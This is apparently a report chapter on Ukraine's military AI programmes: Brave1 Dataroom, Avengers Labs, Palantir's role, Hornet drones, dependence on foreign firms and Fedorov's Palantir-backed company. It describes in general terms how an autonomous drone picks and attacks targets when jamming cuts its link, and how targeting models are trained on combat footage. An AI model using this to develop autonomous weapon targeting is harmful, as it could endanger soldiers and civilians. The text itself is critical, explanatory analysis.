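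Several newer schemes try to turn interest into joint products. In July 2026 Mintsyfra announced a competition with NATO for counter-drone weapons, which suggests that the ministry kept a role in Brave1 after Fedorov left. A Ukrainian team must apply with a company from a NATO country, and the two sides can together give each team up to €1 million, according to InternetUA's *Brave1 та НАТО виділяють до 1 млн євро на спільні оборонні розробки* (2026). The results must then go through Test in Ukraine. Delo.ua's *Україна запускає Brave International* reports that the government has also set common rules for foreign partners under the name Brave International, which had attracted more than €100 million by June.

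The Defence Ministry runs a related web portal, TrophyLab, for studying captured Russian equipment. It received more than 650 applications to register, nearly 400 of them from foreign companies, according to The Ukrainian Tribune's *Nearly 400 foreign companies apply for access to Ukraine's database* (2026). A jammer manufacturer, for example, could learn a good deal from the radio in a Russian drone.

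### Eric Schmidt's drones

Eric Schmidt, Google's chief executive from 2001 to 2011, first entered Ukraine's defence industry as one of the backers who put more than $10 million into D3, a Kyiv accelerator for military start-ups. His own company, Perennial Autonomy, formerly Swift Beat, now makes drones that Ukraine uses in combat, including Merops, which intercepts Shahed attack drones, and Hornet, which flies into ground targets.

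According to The Insider, a Hornet drone finds its target using onboard software that compares the camera image with reference pictures of military equipment. The software checks details such as a vehicle's size, its tracks, the black number plates of the Russian army, and the V and Z markings. It then ranks what it has found and presents a choice for the operator to confirm. If the satellite signal fails, the drone can work out its position from the terrain below.

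If a Hornet loses contact with its operator, it selects a target and attacks on its own, which makes it hard to stop by jamming. Russian jamming can therefore take the decision to attack away from a Ukrainian crew that intended to make it.

A Hornet costs $10,000 to $11,000, often far less than the equipment it destroys. Ukraine gets cheap weapons that improve quickly, while Schmidt's company gets reports from the front and, under the scheme Fedorov announced in March 2026, the chance to train on combat data.

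### How the Brave1 Dataroom trains a model

Brave1 Dataroom opened in January 2026, the month Fedorov moved from Mintsyfra to the Defence Ministry, and both ministries have been credited with it. Ukrainska Pravda's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies train AI on combat data via Brave1 Dataroom* (2026) says Mintsyfra announced it. The Defence Ministry's notice, *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom*, quotes Fedorov as defence minister and lists Mintsyfra, the armed forces, a military intelligence research institute and Palantir as partners.

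Ukraine's first urgent goal is to have interceptor drones that find and follow Shahed drones automatically, because Russia can launch more Shaheds in a night than crews can easily chase by hand.

Soldiers begin the process by recording Russian drones with ordinary and thermal cameras. The footage covers different weather, times of day and sensors, according to the Defence Ministry's June update, *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*. This variety matters because a model trained only on pictures of Shaheds as dark shapes against a blue sky might do well in testing and fail at night.

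People then label the images, marking where the drone is in each frame and what type it is, so that the software has a correct answer to learn from. A company that wants to use these images applies online and must pass a security check. Gosselin-Malo (2026) reports in *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training* that only Ukrainian companies could enter at first because the data was sensitive.

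Inside the Dataroom, the company's model predicts where the drone is in each frame. The training program repeatedly compares these predictions with the labels and adjusts the model to reduce the error. Developers then test the model on frames not used in training. A good result justifies flying the model on an interceptor, and footage from such flights can help train the next version.

On 12 May 2026 Fedorov said that more than 100 companies were using the platform to train over 80 models. By late November it had more than 130 companies, which had developed over 1,000 models, according to *Платформи Brave1 Dataroom та Avengers Labs об'єднають для створення AI-моделей*, in the computing magazine Компьютерное Обозрение. These figures imply a jump from

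80 ÷ 100 = 0.8 models per company to 1,000 ÷ 130 ≈ 7.7.

Developers train many versions of a model before settling on one, so the later count may include versions that the earlier count left out. It probably does not mean that Ukraine has 1,000 different interception systems.

### Avengers Labs and the allies

Avengers Labs does a similar job for a much wider range of targets. The Defence Ministry's innovation centre built it and also develops Delta. Ukrainian defence companies gained access to Avengers Labs in August 2026.

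| | Brave1 Dataroom | Avengers Labs |
|---|---|---|
| Technical basis | Palantir's software | Built by Delta's developers |
| Data | Ordinary and thermal images of aerial targets | More than 5 million labelled frames, mostly from Delta |
| Targets | Shaheds and other drones | Tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and drones |
| Who can join | Ukrainian companies | Ukrainian companies and partner countries |
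| Ukrainian companies | More than 130 (November 2026) | More than 30 (September 2026) |

Companies sign a licence with the Defence Ministry. They must not be under sanctions, do business in Russia, operate in occupied territory, or have owners or managers with ties to Russia, according to the ministry's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*. The full terms are in Cabinet Resolution No. 310 of March 2026.

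Britain became the first foreign partner of Ukraine's Avengers Labs platform on 24 August 2026. Up to 12 British companies were to train and test models on the platform, but they could not download the data or move it elsewhere, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Britain to test drone AI on Ukraine's Avengers Labs platform*. In return, the British government offered the help of British universities, researchers and technology companies. One of the first projects is joint work on low-power AI chips for drones, according to the UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology*. Denmark has since begun to work with Avengers Labs too.

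*Ukraine is now the world's AI war lab* (Ritters, 2026) reports that in March Ukraine gave allies "direct access" to more than two million hours, or 228 years, of drone footage. Those figures probably describe the archive of OCHI, a non-profit Ukrainian system that collects video from more than 15,000 drone crews, and not the data Ukraine opened to its allies. A Reuters report carried by RNZ (2024) fifteen months earlier gave the same two figures for OCHI's archive. The Defence Ministry's announcement, *Ukraine is the first country in the world to open real battlefield data*, mentions millions of labelled frames and says that partners train models *without* direct access to sensitive databases.

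The difference is enormous. At 25 frames a second, two million hours of video contain

2,000,000 × 3,600 × 25 = 180 billion frames.

Five million labelled frames are about one in every 36,000 of those frames. There is little reason to label them all, since consecutive frames are nearly identical, but labels are still scarce compared with footage, which makes them valuable. Many armies can collect video, but few have had people label millions of combat images.

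On 26 November 2026 Brave1 announced a plan to merge the Dataroom with Avengers Labs, which would be the main environment for training and testing, according to LB.ua's *Brave1 Dataroom обєднають з Avengers Labs для розвитку військових ШІ-моделей* (2026). The merger makes technical sense because the Dataroom's developers would gain a larger set of images and Avengers Labs would gain their work on interception.

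### What the programmes have achieved

Macaulay reports that Brave1 had registered over 300 AI-based products by October 2025 and that the armed forces were using more than 70 of them. The Defence Ministry counted three Avengers Labs products in successful battlefield use by September 2026. These official counts of use don't measure how well the products work.

The Defence Ministry gives one direct measure of performance. It says a detection system trained on the Avengers data processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month in Delta and finds 70% of enemy targets in real time. That would greatly help analysts who have several screens to watch, but the figure can only count targets that somebody eventually found, so it leaves out the best-hidden ones. The ministry also gives no false-alarm rate. If each stream produced one false alarm, analysts would have to dismiss more than 3,000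 a day.

The Defence Ministry says that a Brave1 participant has automated 95% of the interception process. The figure refers to how much of the pilot's work the drone does, not how many Shaheds it brings down.

The share of Shaheds intercepted rose from 83% to 91% during Fedorov's six months as defence minister. The Dataroom had little time to contribute to this rise, because it opened at the start of that period and a model trained there still had to reach mass production. Meanwhile, the army was forming platoons of interceptor drones, and Merops was in service.

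A higher rate may not even mean fewer hits. In January 2026 Ukraine's top commander, Oleksandr Syrskyi, said that Russia could produce more than 400 Shahed-type drones a day and planned to reach 1,000. If Russia launched them all, the number getting through each day would go from

400 × 0.17 = 68 to 1,000 × 0.09 = 90.

Ukraine would need to stop more than 93% just to stay level. This is a good argument for automation because training enough human pilots would be slow, but it also shows how quickly Russian factories could cancel out the gain.

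Fedorov's promise of an industry has only partly come true. Swarmer, a Ukrainian start-up whose software coordinates groups of drones, raised $15 million in 2025, the largest publicly announced investment in a Ukrainian defence-technology company since the invasion. Macaulay notes that foreign competitors were raising hundreds of millions, and that some were improving their products in Ukraine. Smith (2026) reports in *Brave1 packs rooms in the US with its Ukraine defence tech roadshow* that Brave1 filled rooms on its March 2026 tour of the United States, but that organisers expected the first deals only three or four months later.

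### Objections to testing in a war

Jorritt Kaminga of RAIN, a defence-AI research firm, called Ukraine "a living laboratory" in Bergengruen's article. Many people would find that troubling, because the soldiers relying on a prototype suffer if it fails, and civilians may suffer if it selects the wrong target, while the company learns from the result in either case. Karp told Bergengruen that Palantir could do things on the battlefield that it could not do at home.

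Ukraine answers that it is defending itself. It did not start the war to test weapons, and keeping prototypes away from the front would leave its soldiers fighting with older tools. Fedorov said that desperation drove the first partnerships. Test in Ukraine also tries out prototypes at a proving ground before combat, a precaution missing in the chaotic first months.

This answer is convincing for an interceptor that chases Shaheds, because few harmless objects in the sky look like one. It is weaker for a Hornet that has lost contact and is choosing among vehicles on a road. A country's right to defend itself does not determine which weapons it may use, and the laws of war protect civilians from both sides.

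Critics also worry about where the technology will go next. "The prospects for proliferation are crazy," Rita Konaev of Georgetown University told Bergengruen, asking what would happen once companies' interests no longer matched those of the United States. Some of this spread is already visible. Taiwan has used Ukraine as a model for its drone programme. The first British project under the Avengers Labs agreement combines Ukrainian data with buried fibre-optic cables that sense movement, to protect military bases from "protestors and hostile actors". The British government suggests that airports and prisons could use it later. According to a source in *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification* (Rozouvan, 2026), Britain may also use the data to help identify targets.

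Ukraine replies that it now chooses its partners. It screens companies, works with foreign ones through agreements between governments, and keeps the footage inside its own system. These controls are much stricter than in 2022, when officials accepted whatever anyone offered. But they protect the footage better than the skill a model learns from it, which a company needs for its next customer. Fedorov himself has called autonomous weapons "the new nuclear weapon", which, if he is right, is a strong reason to control who gets them.

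Legal reviews of Ukrainian drones may also go out of date quickly. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires member states, including Ukraine, to check whether a new weapon would break international law. This is manageable for a missile that stays the same for twenty years, but Ukrainian drones often change every three months, and a retrained model can make a drone behave differently even if the airframe is the same.

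Ukraine's two usual answers, self-defence and careful choice of partners, help less here. Self-defence explains the hurry, but the duty to review applies in wartime too. The Defence Ministry's listed admission criteria concern a company's owners, sanctions and location, not how its weapon behaves.

Labelled data could speed up reviews. Developers could run every new version of a model on a fixed set of images and reject any version that mistakes an ambulance or a farm truck for a target. This would require many labelled images of such vehicles, but the Defence Ministry's list of Avengers Labs' contents includes only military targets.

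## Dependence on private firms and attempts to reduce it

Ukraine can bargain with its combat data, but foreign companies still own the clouds that hold its registers and much of the software that its analysts use. This dependence can hurt Ukraine. A company can start charging for a free service or restrict it, and it can gain more from Ukraine's data than Ukraine does. The officials who brought the company in can also later go into business with its executives.

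### When a free service stops being free

Customers usually come to depend on a free service, a problem known as vendor lock-in. Staff learn to use it, programmers connect other systems to it, and nobody replaces the old servers. If the company later starts charging, the customer has to weigh the price against the cost of leaving.

Suppose a ministry uses a free program and could buy an equally good one for $4 million a year, but switching would cost $15 million in new connections and training. Over five years the alternative costs

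5 × $4 million + $15 million = $35 million,

so the original supplier could charge almost $7 million a year before leaving made financial sense. Lock-in lets it charge up to $3 million a year more than its rival.

Copying Ukraine's data out of a cloud service would be easier than rewriting the applications that rely on that provider's own databases and security tools. The 10 petabytes that Amazon helped to move would take about 93 days to copy over a single 10-gigabit-per-second line at full speed, and less with more lines. Rewriting the applications could take much longer.

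Palantir may be even harder to replace, because the Defence Ministry already uses its technology to analyse air attacks and plan strikes, according to dev.ua. Engineers would have to reconnect each data source to a new program during a war. They would probably run both programs for a while, because a gap in air-attack analysis could lead to deaths.

The best-documented dispute over money involved Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's SpaceX. In September 2022 SpaceX told the Pentagon that it could not keep funding Ukraine's service and asked the US government to take over. CNN reported the request that October, along with SpaceX's estimate that the service would cost more than $120 million for the rest of the year and close to $400 million for the next twelve months. Musk withdrew the request within days of the report.

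Some terminals did go offline over money. CNN reported that Ukraine's military lost about 1,300 of them on 24 October 2022, after funding ran out. SpaceX had been charging $2,500 a month for each, or

1,300 × $2,500 = $3.25 million a month.

That is a small sum by the standards of the war, but without it, soldiers using the terminals in combat lost their connection.

Allies or the companies themselves have usually covered the cost of these services. The Pentagon had a Starlink contract by June 2023, partner countries covered part of Palantir's early costs, and Microsoft has promised free cloud services until the end of 2027. The companies also gain publicity and experience, which gives them a reason not to exploit Ukraine's dependence. But where allies pay, Ukraine depends on their budgets instead of a company's generosity, and those budgets can change after an election.

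### When a company or its government restricts access

A company can limit where its service works, what customers do with it and who may use it. The company's home government can order it to stop providing the service, or withdraw access that the government has been paying for.

In 2022 Ukraine planned to attack the Russian fleet at Sevastopol with naval drones guided over Starlink. The service did not cover occupied Crimea, and Elon Musk refused an emergency request to extend it. He later wrote that agreeing would have made SpaceX "explicitly complicit in a major act of war". Musk's biographer, Walter Isaacson, first wrote that Musk had switched off existing coverage, then corrected himself.

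In July 2025, Reuters reported that, according to its sources, Musk had ordered engineers to cut Starlink coverage in parts of Ukraine, including areas of Kherson region, during the Ukrainian counter-offensive of late September 2022. Troops lost communications and an attempt to surround a Russian position stalled. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. The company's president, Gwynne Shotwell, had acknowledged a separate restriction in February 2023, saying that SpaceX had taken steps to limit Ukraine's use of Starlink to control drones.

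In March 2025, shortly after Donald Trump and Zelensky argued in the Oval Office, the US government suspended Ukrainian accounts on a system it uses to share commercial satellite images it has bought. Maxar, an American satellite company that supplies images to the system, confirmed the suspension and said the government had made the decision. Washington had also paused intelligence sharing, but after talks in Saudi Arabia on 11 March it agreed to resume it.

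Ukraine still had other sources of satellite imagery. In 2022, a Ukrainian charity had used public donations to buy the country's military access to a radar satellite run by the Finnish company ICEYE. One satellite can't replace a large American fleet, but the US government could not cut off Ukraine's access to it by restricting its own image portal.

In 2026 Musk's control over Starlink worked in Ukraine's favour. Fedorov persuaded him to switch off terminals that Russian forces were using, according to NPR's *Zelenskyy fires Ukraine's tech-savvy defense minister in government reshuffle*. This was a success for Fedorov, but it depended on the cooperation of Musk, who had earlier refused Ukraine's request over Crimea.

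These cases all concern communications and imagery, so they don't prove that a company would cut off Ukraine's AI software. They do show that the software is vulnerable to losing its data. Palantir's MetaConstellation needs fresh satellite images, and without them it could keep running but have less and less to analyse. Defense News reports that Palantir also earns roughly half its revenue from US government contracts. That gives the company a strong reason to follow Washington's lead.

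Companies have restricted other armed forces' access to AI services. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud storage and AI services for an Israeli military unit after the Guardian reported that the unit was using Microsoft's cloud for mass surveillance of Palestinians. A supplier may also depend on another supplier. Palantir's Maven system, which the US military uses, runs on an Anthropic model, and in March 2026 Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, answered questions about a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon (Fortune, *Palantir CEO Alex Karp says there was ‘never a sense’*, 2026). A contract with Palantir alone might not protect Ukraine from a dispute involving one of Palantir's suppliers.

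How quickly a cut-off would affect Ukraine depends on where the software runs. A supplier can immediately switch off a program that runs on its own servers. A copy on servers that Ukraine controls could keep running for a time, but without repairs or updates. Ukraine has good security reasons not to publish where each of its Palantir tools runs.

Fedorov defended the partnership in June 2026 by calling Palantir "an IT weapon that we have in our hands" and saying that Russia lacks it, according to dev.ua's *Mikhail Fedorov about Palantir*. That is a fair reason for Ukraine to keep using the software even though the supply might stop, but it also needs a plan in case it loses access.

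### Who owns the data, the models and the improvements

Work on the Brave1 Dataroom produces at least three valuable things: labelled combat footage, models that companies train on it, and improvements that Palantir's engineers may make to their own product. Ukraine could keep full ownership of the footage and still give away much of the value of the models and product improvements.

The official announcements are vague about all three. In its launch notice, the Defence Ministry says that Ukrainian companies train "their own AI models" on the platform. This wording suggests that the developers own the resulting models, but it does not amount to a licence. Digital State UA's *Ukraine Launches Brave1 Dataroom with Palantir to Train AI Models* adds that the Dataroom may later become a channel for sharing battlefield-tested algorithms with allies, but leaves open whether the state or the developer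 would have the right to share them.

EconoTimes found that the releases also don't specify who owns the datasets or whether Palantir can see them, keep them or use them outside the platform. Palantir described its general policy in a 2020 company blog post, writing that "we do not and cannot reuse or transfer our clients' data". The post predates the Dataroom by more than five years and doesn't describe its terms.

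Even if Palantir follows that policy strictly, it can learn from the work. If its engineers found that their software handled blurred thermal images badly and fixed it, the company could sell the improved software to another army without copying any Ukrainian images. Clearview's product improved in much the same way, and there is no obvious reason why Palantir's would be different.

Valerii Markus, a serviceman and former chief sergeant, asked on Facebook what Ukraine gets in return for opening up its combat data. In Al Jazeera's English version of his remarks, as reported by EconoTimes, he warns that others could turn the data into money and influence.

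Part of the answer to Markus is that Ukraine gets software it would otherwise have to build or buy, and that it restricts who gets access. Officials told Bergengruen as early as 2024 that they wanted to preserve valuable battlefield data for Ukraine's own defence industry. But limits on access don't determine who owns what is developed with the data. The Defence Ministry could publish the ownership terms without revealing any footage, and that would answer Markus much better than a general promise of security.

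### Fedorov's company and Karp's investment

Fedorov announced his new defence-technology company on 1 September 2026, 48 days after Zelensky dismissed him. He wrote that Karp would be "the first key investor", according to the Ukrainian news site NV. Neither man disclosed the sum. Both wore clothes with the Palantir logo in their joint video, but Karp appears to be investing in a personal capacity, according to Lunden's *Out of the Ministry and into the VC hotseat* (2026).

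Karp said the company's purpose is to turn Ukrainian knowledge of modern warfare into a product for allied countries. Fedorov was also raising an investment fund. Euromaidan Press' *Fired Ukraine defense chief Fedorov launches defense-tech company with Palantir CEO backing* lists the fund's three priorities as battlefield robots, jet-powered interceptor drones and cheap AI-guided missiles. Mukhina reports in *We found the key to the Russians* (2026) that Fedorov credited contacts built around Palantir with helping to raise the fund.

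Tetiana Nikolaienko, a journalist and deputy head of the Public Anti-Corruption Council at the Defence Ministry, objected that the ministry under Fedorov had given Palantir military data and that Karp had then invested in the former minister's company. The Ukrainian weekly Дзеркало тижня reported her written remarks on 2 September, along with a reminder from the opposition MP Oleksii Honcharenko that Fedorov must still protect state secrets.

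Nikolaienko's description of the data goes further than the public evidence, since nobody has published what Palantir can see in the Dataroom. Her concern about integrity doesn't depend on this. If officials see a supplier's chief executive invest in a former minister's business, some may treat suppliers more favourably in the hope of similar backing, even without being promised anything.

Fedorov says that Karp called soon after the dismissal to suggest that they "do something together", and that he asked to come back to the idea later. By this account, there was no business proposal while he was in office. The early history also fits an innocent explanation, because Mintsyfra accepted Palantir's free software when Ukraine badly needed help. Fedorov has said that Ukraine "will be the priority" in his new work, as the Kyiv Independent also reported in *Ukraine's former Defense Minister Fedorov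 to open defense tech company*.

Nikolaienko compared Fedorov's move with a rule at the Defence Procurement Agency, which buys weapons for the Defence Ministry. The rule bars former employees who join private companies from signing contracts with the agency for a year, according to Censor.NET's *Fedorov’s move to collaborate with Palantir breaches the principles of integrity*. The agency wrote the rule for its own staff, so it does not cover a former minister.

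Article 26 of Ukraine's Law on Prevention of Corruption bars former officials, for one year after leaving office, from working for or doing business with private companies they supervised or took decisions about during their last year in office. It also bars them indefinitely from using information from their official work for their own benefit, except where the law allows it.

Fedorov launched the Dataroom with Palantir in January 2026, so a business contract between him and Palantir before July 2027 could violate this article. Karp's private money may not be covered, because the one-year restriction refers to private companies and registered sole traders. Whether the restriction applies would depend on who signed which agreements, and the two men's announcements don't specify this. In their reported remarks, neither Nikolaienko nor Honcharenko offered evidence that Fedorov had broken the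 law.

The investment also affects Ukraine's dependence because Fedorov, who was Palantir's closest ally in the Ukrainian government, took his contacts and his knowledge of the deals with him. His successors have to manage a partnership he built. They may need some of the same contacts, and would now reach them through a private company that could one day try to sell them something.

### Which parts Ukraine could replace

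Ukraine's best protection against all of these risks is a substitute that already works, because a supplier has less power over a customer who can switch. The availability of such substitutes varies a good deal between layers of technology.

| Layer | Main foreign supplier | Alternative | Working substitute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting | Amazon, Microsoft and Google | Each other, or servers in Ukraine | Yes for one provider, with time to move; not for all three at once |
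| Analysis | Palantir | Delta and Marichka | Yes for a shared map and drone video; unproven for strike planning |
| Training data | Palantir, through the Dataroom | Avengers Labs | Largely yes |
| Models | Google, for language | Ukrainian detection models; a national language model | Yes for finding targets; only partly for language |

Using three cloud companies protects Ukraine if one of them raises its prices or withdraws, as long as ministries keep usable copies of the most important registers with more than one. But all three are American, so a single decision in Washington could affect them together, as the imagery suspension showed. Ukraine could avoid that risk by moving the data back to Ukraine, but this would put it within range of Russian missiles again.

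A European provider would reduce both dangers, and European governments have their own reasons to want one. Palantir's Louis Mosley complained in November 2026 that backing Ukraine had become controversial in the United States while support for Israel was drawing a backlash in Europe, Mukhina reports. In Britain, critics doubt that Palantir's safeguards for sensitive government and health data can be independently verified. The British government has launched a fund to encourage domestic alternatives to companies like Palantir, according to Lunden.

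The backlash could eventually help Ukraine by producing competitors it can buy from, but for now it makes Palantir a more awkward partner. Gonzalez writes in *Ukrainian ex-defense minister launches Palantir-backed military tech firm* (2026) that Fedorov's venture risks alienating Kyiv's European backers because Ukrainian expertise is likely to go to American firms. Ukraine needs those backers' money more than any one program, so it has reason to offer them more joint projects on its own systems, as it has done with Avengers Labs.

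Ukraine already has its own shared map for analysis, Delta, so it does not need a foreign one. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, considers Ukraine's combat control systems, more than its weapons production, its unique export. But Ukraine still has no proven substitute for Palantir's planning work at headquarters.

Marichka, a planning assistant, is an attempt to fill part of that gap. The Central Research Institute of the Armed Forces presented it in July 2026, a week after Fedorov's dismissal. The institute's head, Yurii Kliat, compared it to ChatGPT. RBC-Ukraine reports that, by the army's norms, a regiment or brigade commander takes 6 to 12 hours to reach a decision and works through about 20 documents, and that Kliat expects Marichka to cut the time to minutes. It is meant to collect and check information, compare the two sides' strength, estimate losses and supplies, and model possible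 actions on an interactive map.

The commander keeps the final decision. But suppose he spends ten minutes on a plan that draws on 20 documents. That leaves

10 × 60 ÷ 20 = 30 seconds per document,

which is enough to notice a strange conclusion and too little to check the reasoning behind it. Commanders could choose to spend some of the hours that Marichka saves on checking.

When Marichka was presented in July, it was a prototype that had only completed tasks on test data, not on the secret information that real plans depend on. The developers still had to secure its communication channels before loading orders and documents marked "for official use" and "secret". More highly classified material would come later. Marichka may eventually become the rival to Palantir that Amir describes. The institute keeps Marichka's technical characteristics secret, so it's unclear whether it uses a foreign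 model.

Ukraine's position is strongest on training data, because Avengers Labs doesn't need Palantir's platform. The planned merger of Avengers Labs with the Dataroom would reduce the dependence further. But the Dataroom's thermal images of Shaheds would have to be transferred in a usable form, with their labels, and developers would have to adapt their tools.

Ukrainian companies already train their own models to detect tanks and drones. Once a model runs on a drone's onboard computer, a supplier cannot easily switch it off remotely, but the companies still need foreign chips to run it.

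Dependence is harder to reduce for language models. The mobile operator Kyivstar is developing a national language model with Mintsyfra by training Google's Gemma further on Ukrainian text, which is far cheaper than training a new model from scratch. This dependence is safer than Diia.AI's reliance on Gemini because Google could not remotely switch off a copy of Gemma on a Ukrainian server. The national model was still in development when the ministry described it in February 2026. Even a finished version would quickly become outdated, and Ukraine would then have to wait for Google or another developer to release a better base model, or find the money to train one itself.
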